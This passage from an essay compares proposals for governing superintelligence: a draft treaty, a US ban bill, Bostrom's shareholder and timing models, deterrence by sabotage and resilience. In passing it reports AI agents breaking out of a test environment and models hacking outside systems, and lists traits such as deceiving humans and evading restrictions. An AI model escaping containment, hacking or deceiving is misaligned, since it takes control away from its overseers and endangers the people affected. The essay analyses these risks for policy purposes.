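The council could respond to a violation by imposing sanctions or making the country give up chips, though either of its members could block this. For emergencies, the draft authorises "Protective Actions", which a state could take on its own against members or non-members. These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The state would have to explain publicly what it was doing and when it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

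Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as one precedent. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons, and a clause promising not to retaliate would reassure few people if American bombs hit a Chinese data centre. Miotti mentions only export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services, which are less dangerous but would also do less to stop a determined great power.

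A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but first it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say these terms go further than any they readily found in earlier treaties. They wanted to avoid a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country willing to break the agreement might also refuse to give up its chips and equipment before leaving, so the clause would mainly give the other countries a clear legal basis for acting against it.

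#### The arms-control precedents

Several older treaties contain similar rules. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a numerical cap like the proposed one on training. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the leading naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, so states have accepted limits below what they already had. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely.

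Scher and colleagues say such precedents show that states can agree to rules of this kind, but do not guarantee that the rules will work. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty. States gave up blinding lasers easily because armies had other weapons and nobody expected lasers to decide the balance of power. None of these treaties required states to stop research across a large civilian industry, so the draft's most demanding requirement is the one with the least precedent. Scher and colleagues would, however, let governments build up to the full agreement in stages.

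### A national ban in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before deploying a system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

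The bill looks for dangerous abilities, where the draft treaty counts operations. It also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
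- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

This list describes what people fear more directly than a limit on computing operations does, but it covers much existing AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves, in their press release, attribute two of these traits to current models: hacking and automating research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives evidence for the second, citing Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy such systems. Read literally, it would be harsher on today's models than MIRI's treaty, which would let people keep using them.

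Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, a term the existing bill uses once and never defines, according to Reason.

A national ban also leaves foreign developers free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The bill would tell the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect whether or not any were reached. An American law could still help secure a treaty by showing that the United States was willing to restrain its own companies.

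### Objections to a ban

#### Nobody can define it in advance

Superintelligence does not exist, and a law banning it must define where it begins. Descriptions of the American bill differ on this threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Bernie Sanders' Senate office, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would also cover AGI. Fortune's account of the bill uses only "exceeds".

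The draft treaty avoids most of this difficulty by banning large training runs whatever they produce. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They therefore set the limit low and accept that it will stop many harmless models. Speed limits also rule out some harmless driving, but the treaty would give up much more. Nobody knows whether a limit of 10^24 operations is low enough.

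Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who doubts that superintelligence is close, would rather target fully autonomous self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people making decisions along the way. He thinks regulators could define and control this more easily than superintelligence. They would have to decide how much human involvement keeps a loop from counting as closed, and people could still reach superintelligence by slower methods. But a rule against closed loops appeals to people who disagree about almost everything else, and it would not restrict most research.

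#### It restricts research

Scher and colleagues call research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend this one as unavoidable, since better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on chips useless. They cite American law on nuclear secrets, under which information about weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional when applied to ideas that private citizens develop themselves. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

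Nuclear secrecy began inside a wartime government project, whereas machine learning is a public science whose main conferences attract about 70,000 people. A method that makes a chatbot cheaper to train may also help a laboratory that studies proteins. Officials would therefore find it hard to separate general research from applied research, and would often have to judge work they did not fully understand.

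The power to monitor researchers and data centres could also serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues respond that a superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control. This is a good reply to those who would let the race continue, but a weaker one to advocates of a joint project that divides control among many members.

#### A temporary ban could become permanent

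The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving their problems and agree that their methods work. They think this could take decades. Because the council decides by consensus, either superpower could keep the ban in place even if the rest of the world wanted it lifted.

Safety research might also stall. Scher and colleagues believe that the hardest problems will appear only in very capable systems, which the agreement would prevent anyone from building. Experiments on weaker models might then never give scientists enough confidence to continue. Some developers hope to avoid this by having AI do the safety research, so that a short pause would be enough. One objection is that an AI capable enough to help might be misaligned, and people would struggle to know whether to trust its answers.

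The opposite failure, in which the ban collapses too soon, seems at least as likely. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left it in 2019. If a ban collapsed after ten years, a new race could start with better hardware. Researchers would still have had those ten years, which Scher and colleagues think might reduce the risk substantially.

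#### Waiting costs lives

About 60 million people die each year, and superintelligence might find treatments that would save many of them. The draft treaty allows medical AI and the use of existing models, which would reduce this loss but not remove it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a ten-year delay lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 400 million lives on average. About 600 million people die in the meantime. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay loses more lives than it saves, but if superintelligence would have saved half, the delay saves a net 100 million.

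Bostrom has tried to estimate how much a delay would harm people now alive, and the result depends heavily on how quickly waiting reduces the risk. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a much longer wait, since extinction would prevent them from existing. But governments would be asking people who are already ill to accept that harm, and the treaty's supporters would need to show them that the delay was making superintelligence safer.

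## Bostrom's later proposal of companies with shareholders worldwide

Between 2014 and 2019, Bostrom moved from a general commitment to benefit all humanity, to cooperation between the leading groups, and then to effective global governance. In 2025 he tentatively proposed something much closer to what already exists, rather than a treaty organisation or a ban. Under open global investment (OGI), companies build AGI, people and governments all over the world can buy shares in them, and each company's home government sets its safety rules.

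Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", or more precisely an ideal that the status quo partly resembles. In mid-2025 investors in most countries could already buy shares in Meta or Google's parent company, Alphabet, although a few people held controlling stakes in both. OpenAI and Anthropic raised money privately, but large investors from friendly countries could probably have negotiated a stake. Supporting the model can therefore simply mean opposing moves away from it, such as nationalisation.

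Bostrom gives three reasons for this model. Property law is old and well tested, so it may hold up better under strain than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership spreads the gains and gives powerful people, at home and abroad, a personal interest in protecting the company rather than seizing or sabotaging it. The model could also start at once, with private money and the support of existing companies, which matters a lot if AGI is only a few years away.

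Bostrom intends OGI for the period before full superintelligence. He expects governance to need rethinking after that, perhaps with the help of superintelligent advisers. Governments could add international safety standards, monitoring or arms control treaties to OGI, so someone who supports it can also support an inspectorate. But Bostrom accepts that anyone who wants to stop AGI altogether should look for another model.

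### How AGI Corp would work

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary American company called AGI Corp. Private investors, charities and state investment funds from any country can own part of it. Even rival governments can buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for each country. The US government can block unsafe products, vet staff to keep out spies, and stop work on more advanced models until the company meets government standards.

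Either the company or the government could therefore block a dangerous system, whereas a government's own project has only one veto. This advantage shrinks when both want to hurry, as they might if they feared China was about to overtake them. Bostrom also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials working inside the company, or even a public-private partnership.

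Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one such company or several. If AGI resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If AGI could escape human control, a single company with a long lead would have time to stop and test its safeguards. The United States could create that lead by licensing only AGI Corp, letting it buy its competitors and pressing other countries to forbid rival projects. That would require much the same enforcement as a joint project with a legal monopoly.

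Shared ownership might ease a race between several companies. In the two-developer example, investors who owned equal parts of both companies would collect a total of 100 if both were careful, and an average of 70 if both rushed. They would gain nothing from one company beating the other. But founders and managers whose fortunes depend on a single company would still want it to win, and they may control the votes.

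#### Votes and profits

AGI Corp could issue several classes of share. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but some carry one vote, some 10 and some 1,000. Anyone could buy the ordinary shares. The company might reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, and give the most powerful ones to founders or other important parties.

Suppose the company has 10,000 shares, of which 100 carry 1,000 votes each and the other 9,900 carry one. The holders of the 100 special shares own 1% of the company and cast 100,000 of the 109,900 votes, or about 91%. If China bought the full 20% in ordinary shares, it would receive a fifth of the profits but cast less than 2% of the votes.

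Bostrom says that his numbers are only illustrative and that profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. He also suggests the United States could offer the special shares to countries that cooperate on chip exports or safety. Governments would then have real influence, as they did in Intelsat. If the founders kept those shares, the rest of the world would have an investment in AGI but almost no say over it.

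#### Protecting foreign owners

A government that hosts the most valuable company in history will be tempted to seize it. To guard against this, Bostrom suggests public pledges, new laws and treaties, and moving some data centres and intellectual property abroad. He also hopes that influential American investors would resist a seizure that threatened their money.

American law already gives the government considerable power over such a company. The government can block or limit foreign investment on security grounds, and the Defense Production Act lets it require the company to fill government orders first. Constitutional protection of property is strong but has failed in the past. In 1935, after the government had cancelled promises to repay debts in gold, the Supreme Court denied the creditors compensation by five votes to four. A government could also ruin foreign owners without taking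 their shares, by forbidding the company to sell its best model. Bostrom wants the government to keep that power for safety reasons, so investors would have to trust its motives.

His most unusual safeguard would let other countries, acting together, shut down the American data centres. Suppose nine countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send the data centres a message signed with it. The machines run only while messages keep arriving from at least four countries, so six would have to stop sending to shut them down. The machines would then stay off until enough countries believed that the United States was respecting their rights.

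No single country could stop the company, and the United States would gain nothing by blocking the messages, because the shutdown happens when they stop arriving. But an enemy could also trigger the shutdown by cutting the communication links. American engineers might disable the shutdown mechanism, as they might disable the kill switches in Forethought's plan.

### Is it fairer than a national project?

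Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to compare OGI with an American government project. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything.

If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population, owned the whole project in equal parts, the Gini coefficient for its ownership worldwide would be about 0.96. The coefficient comes from a curve that plots the running total of ownership across everyone in the world, from the smallest owner to the largest. Here the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then climbs straight to 100%. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so it equals 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area.

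To estimate inequality under OGI, Bostrom starts with the Gini coefficient of world wealth, which is about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than other wealth (the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of all wealth), so he guesses that the coefficient for world share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92. By this measure, OGI is slightly fairer than American ownership, though both are extremely unequal.

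The comparison makes the national project look better than it should by assuming that Americans would benefit equally from it, which they probably would not. It also makes OGI look better by assuming that people would own AGI companies in the same proportions as they own shares in general, though founders and early investors might hold far more. Bostrom adds that taxes on the profits would help people who own no shares, but he concedes that most of the tax on an American company would go to the United States.

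Bostrom's figures count against an American monopoly but not against an international project. When the members of one group own everything in equal shares, the Gini coefficient is 1 minus that group's share of the world's population. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 9% of the world's people, so a project that all their residents owned equally would score about 0.91, the same as OGI.

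They also describe ownership better than control. If a handful of founders held the special shares in the earlier example, and the remaining votes were distributed in the same way as world share ownership, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.99, which is higher than under the national project.

### What critics say about the model

In *Open Global Investment*, a summary for the website AISafety.info, Algon (2025) sorts the objections into three groups: that the model won't work, that it won't do enough, and that it will have bad side effects.

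The proposal may not work in China, the most likely home of a leading developer outside the United States, because foreign shareholders have weaker legal protection there and the Communist Party can interfere in companies. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. That is logically correct, but for now the model is mainly a proposal about American companies.

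The objection that OGI would not do enough is more serious, because the international race would continue. Bostrom himself says that a chance to buy shares is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though it might make them hurry less. The US government might also refuse to sell rivals the most capable systems. Dividends would do little to reassure a country that fears another state gaining a decisive strategic advantage, since that state could stop paying them. Bostrom answers that a national project or a privately held company would offer rivals even less, which is probably true but does not make OGI a solution to the race.

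In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised the main complaint about side effects, which was that OGI would legitimise enormous rewards for people who made the world more dangerous. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he did not want to add to the risk of human extinction. By August 2025 the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Bostrom replied that those people had acted within the existing rules and that moral criticism might suit the case better than confiscation. His model would allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, but not taxes approaching 100%.

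### When to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) turns from the question of who should build superintelligence to when it should be built. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime. Similarly, if superintelligence is delayed, many people whom it might have cured would die.

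In the paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. They would have about 1,400 years if the launch succeeded and superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would give people longer lives on average unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

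A more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. At first, waiting a month adds about 2.5 years to average life expectancy, mostly by making success more likely, and subtracts about 2.3 years because some people die before the launch. The gain shrinks as the risk falls. After 8.1 months the gain equals the loss, so that is the best time to launch, even though the risk is still almost 19%.

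The best delay varies widely with the assumptions, as these results from the same model show.

| Risk of an immediate launch | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 6.8 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

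Very slow research often makes waiting pointless, and very fast research makes a short wait sufficient.

The result depends heavily on the person-affecting assumption, which counts only the interests of people now alive. In the 20% case, Bostrom's formula implies that a ten-year wait would reduce the risk of extinction to about 7%, but would shorten the life expectancy of people now alive by almost 100 years on average. Someone who also cares about future generations would probably think the wait worthwhile.

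#### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the later models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI's draft treaty would instead stop developers long before they reached AGI.

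The plan depends on keeping the system secure while researchers study it. A system capable enough to teach them a lot might also escape or attract thieves. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 with far less ability than a superintelligence would have. The developer also needs time to pause. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use up its own lead to do this, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart.

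Bostrom warns at length about badly designed pauses. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may reject a later one that they need. Development may move to less careful countries or, if the rules exempt national security, into military programmes. Like others in the debate over a ban, he also fears that a pause could strengthen authoritarian government, be followed by explosive progress on better hardware, or become permanent.

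Bostrom thinks that a tightly enforced global ban would be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. He is also wary of giving an international body wide discretion over timing, since at each deadline it might find a reason to wait a little longer. He is more favourable to a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

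#### Häggström's criticism

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views about AI. He finds it odd that a founder of longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations, would count only people now alive. He also regards Bostrom's statement of that limit as a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can disown the conclusions as the result of one perspective while policymakers take them as advice.

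Häggström's other objections apply even if only living people count. Many of them care about what happens after their deaths, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient decides whether to have the operation, while a few companies and governments would decide for everybody whether to build superintelligence.

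Bostrom answered similar complaints from other critics on LessWrong, where he had also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct or that he "would all-things-considered endorse" it. He thought its implications were worth working out because it might be part of a more plausible view. He also pointed out that analysing a choice doesn't settle who should make it.

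This is a fair defence of the calculations, and the paper says that they don't support any particular policy on their own. But it also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson, and its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that the choice of analogy depends on whose interests count. Häggström has reason to expect that people will quote the slogan without the assumptions behind it.

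### Has Bostrom changed his mind?

Bostrom has not withdrawn his argument that a race could produce a disaster nobody wants. In his paper on open global investment, he says that people should favour genuine worldwide cooperation whenever they can, and presents his own model as a second-best option in case they don't. On feasibility, he doubts that existing international efforts could become an effective authority in time, because history suggests that this could take many years or decades, and he told one critic that AI was more likely to be aligned than shut down.

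But his position has changed in other ways too. In 2019 he deliberately said almost nothing about how much the drawbacks of strong global governance should count, and in 2026 he described several of them as serious dangers. He has also started to count the lives that would be lost through delay. In 2003 he showed that very long delays could in theory be worthwhile from an impersonal perspective, and his 2014 book ended by calling the reduction of existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, at least from that perspective. He has not retracted either claim. He planned to analyse timing from the impersonal perspective as well, but in the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he left that for future work that "might never get done".

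Bostrom gives people who care mainly about those alive today a new reason to hurry, if the benefits are as large as he assumes, but he gives none to people who put great weight on future generations. Neither group has a reason to think that shareholders can replace an agreement between governments. In a close race, even the short pause that Bostrom now favours would require the United States and China to stop together and each to check that the other had stopped.

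## The case for national leadership, deterrence and resilience

Some strategists and officials do not want the world's safety to depend on an agreement between the United States and China. One group wants a democracy to win the race and set the terms for everyone else. Another expects rival states to restrain each other through threats. A third doubts superintelligence would transform the world quickly, and wants societies to get better at withstanding harm.

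### A democracy far in front

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument for national leadership in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027. AI systems could then take over AI research and make perhaps ten years of progress in one. If they sped up military research in the same way, a lead of a year or two would be equivalent to decades at the old pace. Aschenbrenner compared this advantage to the technological lead that the American-led coalition had when it crushed Iraq's army in 1991.

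He wanted a democracy to have that lead because he feared that a dictator with superintelligence could never be removed, whereas American courts and elections had restrained governments for two centuries. He also wanted the lead to be long, so that the country could spend months making a system safe and still stay in front, as it could with a two-year lead.

Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty was fanciful while the race was close. He argued that governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see that a few months' lead might decide who dominated the world, so each would expect the other to break out of the agreement. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clearly winning. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

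He therefore accepts most of Bostrom's argument, including the danger of a close race. But he thinks a sufficiently dominant leader could prevent the bad outcome alone, because it could slow down without losing. He expected the US government to run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. As of December 2026, private companies still run the leading projects.

### What the United States does now

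President Trump also wants American leadership but does not share Aschenbrenner's fear of the technology. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down. Trump responded by calling the existential threat a "hoax" and saying that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised to lead safely and watch the technology through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that there was no reason to pause development or restrict it through new global structures. He added that international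 dialogue must not drift towards global governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish news report *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

The administration offers other countries partnership instead. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged free-market economies to pursue "innovation sovereignty". He meant that a country should judge its independence by what it contributes to future breakthroughs, and should not try to build the whole AI supply chain at home.

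This position makes sense if AI is mainly a source of growth, because an international regulator would then cost a great deal, protect people from very little and give America's rivals a say over its companies. Holding it means denying that competition is leading towards a disaster, a much larger disagreement with Bostrom than Aschenbrenner's. Few other governments go as far. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's stance even with Xi Jinping's. But Roytburg reports that when the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures before the General Assembly, neither the United States nor China supported them.

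#### A voluntary framework and a compulsory recall

American policy is less hands-off than it sounds. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order giving federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before they release a frontier model. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

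Under the framework, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the directive as an order to stop foreigners from using them. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

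The June order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that it amounts to a licensing system in practice. By mid-October the government had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could still share models with other governments. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order depends on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. This objection weakens the argument that the United States can be trusted because its institutions restrain its leaders.

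A government that can make a company recall a finished model has much of the power it would need to carry out its side of an agreement with China. But the recall also showed foreign hospitals, companies and ministries that Washington could cut them off from the best models without consulting them.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks for:

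1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

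Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

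Outside auditors could catch weaknesses that a company's own staff had missed or played down. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But the auditors report to the company's board, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring them.

In the example of the two developers, each would still be better off rushing if there were no penalty for breaking a promise. If both feared a shared catastrophe, trustworthy audits could be enough to keep them careful, provided each could see the other's results. Altman and Amodei seem to recognise the limits of self-regulation. Six days before the signing, they told the UN Security Council that the risks called for action by governments rather than self-regulation, according to *AI CEOs Warn UN Security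 Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026).

#### How long is the American lead?

National leadership can replace an agreement only if the leader has time to be careful, and the United States probably does not have enough. Scher and colleagues estimated that it could pause for six months, a quarter of the two years Aschenbrenner hoped for. The leading American companies are also so evenly matched that if one paused for six months, another would overtake it long before China caught up. The government could prevent this by merging the companies or making them all pause at once, but the current administration wants to do neither.

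The United States could try to lengthen its lead, for example by denying China chips, but that would give China more reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman describe this kind of self-defeating race.

A supporter of national leadership can reply that six months is better than nothing, and that the United States would have less if China secretly broke an agreement. This is a good argument against giving up the lead for a promise that no one can check. It is much weaker against an agreement with reliable inspections, which would give both countries more time than the American lead can.

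### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one country pulled ahead, its rivals would try to stop it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would notice a project of that size and would have two reasons to stop it: the United States could dominate China if the project succeeded, and China might be destroyed along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of the superintelligence.

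China would therefore try to sabotage the project, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. If both governments know this, neither gains by starting. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it already describes the leading states' position. A rival could begin with spying and covert interference, then escalate to openly attacking data centres if milder measures failed.

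The deterrence proposal is modelled on mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither could gain by striking first. No world authority imposed this restraint, and the two governments agreed on little, but each could see what the other was able to do.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to make the new standoff as stable as possible. They argue that governments should explain in advance how they would respond to a bid for dominance, so that a small act of sabotage does not turn into a war by mistake. Governments should also build large data centres far from cities to reduce deaths from an attack. Inspections could reassure each side that the other was not seeking dominance. Besides deterrence, their strategy includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making the economy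 and armed forces more competitive.

The case for deterrence depends on Bostrom's claims about decisive power and dangerous competition, because a state would hardly risk war over a technology that did not threaten its survival. But advocates of deterrence deny that only an agency above the competitors can restrain them.

#### A weaker punishment

Sabotage is a weaker deterrent than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests, because it mainly takes away what a state hoped to gain, while nuclear retaliation punishes the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding back is worth 40 to a state, winning superintelligence is worth 100, and being stopped by sabotage is worth minus 20. If the rival has a 50% chance of stopping a bid, the bid is worth 40 on average, the same as holding back. To deter the bid, the rival must therefore be more likely than not to succeed. If failure instead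 meant nuclear retaliation, worth minus 1,000, a risk of about 6% would be enough.

The timing is also harder than in nuclear deterrence. A government can retaliate after a nuclear attack, when there is no doubt about what has happened, but it has to sabotage a superintelligence project before the project succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late.

#### Seeing a bid for dominance

Satellites can photograph missile silos and large data centres, but a photograph of a data centre does not show whether it is serving customers or automating AI research. The important advance might be a better algorithm, which would not be visible from outside. Spies could find out more, though the threat of sabotage gives every developer a reason to hide its best work, spread it over more sites and protect it better.

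Poor information also leads to false alarms. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in one year out of 20. Intelligence services detect 80% of these bids, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without a bid. Over a century, they would raise about four correct alarms and nine or ten false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had made no bid. If it waited for more evidence, it would miss some real bids.

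It is also unclear what should count as a bid. A company's AI might do 30% of its research one year, 60% the next and 90% the year after. Each step would be a moderate extension of what its rivals already do, and none would obviously justify a war. A red line at 30% would threaten ordinary commercial research, while a line at 90% might leave only weeks to act. If the two governments drew their lines in different places, one could cross the other's without knowing it.

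States could reduce these dangers by agreeing on what is forbidden and letting each other check, but they would then have the main parts of a treaty. Inspecting a suspected data centre would also be much safer than attacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a treaty needs threats behind it, as the "Protective Actions" in MIRI's draft show, and that the threats exist whether or not anyone signs. Deterrence is more convincing as a way to enforce an agreement between great powers than as a replacement for one. It also gives most countries no influence of their own. Australia, for example, could not credibly threaten an American or Chinese project.

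### Building societies that can take a blow

Advocates of resilience question how quickly any AI could give its owner decisive power. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation to develop the resilience view. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will.

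Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers spend four years finding a new drug and eight years on trials and approval. If AI cut the search to a day, patients would still wait about eight years instead of 12. The total would fall by only a third, even though the search had become more than a thousand times faster. Kapoor and colleagues want to know which delays protect patients and which ones a better institution could shorten, and they do not treat the remaining wait as a reason to relax.

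The same reasoning applies to military power. A state with superintelligence might design better weapons quickly, but it would still have to build factories, test the weapons and train people to use them. Its rivals might have years to respond. If so, the first premise of Bostrom's argument would be false, or a decisive advantage would at least be much less likely, and there would be much less reason for a powerful global authority.

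In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own. They also warn that restricting AI to a few trusted developers could make society more fragile, because a failure in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it.

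Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences besides alignment, and think resilience is the most neglected. A request for a persuasive email, for instance, may come from a salesman or a fraudster, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. A filter in the recipient's email program may be more likely to stop the fraud, and it works whichever model the fraudster used. Similar defences could include repairing software flaws faster, keeping spare capacity in hospitals and preparing ways to run essential services when computers fail.

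#### How fast can harm travel?

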